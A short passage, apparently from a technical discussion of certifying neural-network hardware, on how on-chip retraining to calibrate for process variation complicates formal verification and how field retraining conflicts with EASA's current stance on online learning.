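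Some designs retrain the network on the chip. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues (2026) cite 2018 work that does this to calibrate for process variation. Retraining in the factory produces different weights for each chip, so a proof for the original weights no longer applies and the designer has to verify each new set. Retraining in the field would probably count as online learning, which EASA does not accept at this stage. If so, a chip that drifts in service would have to return for recalibration, or the designer would have to include the expected drift in the variation set from the start.
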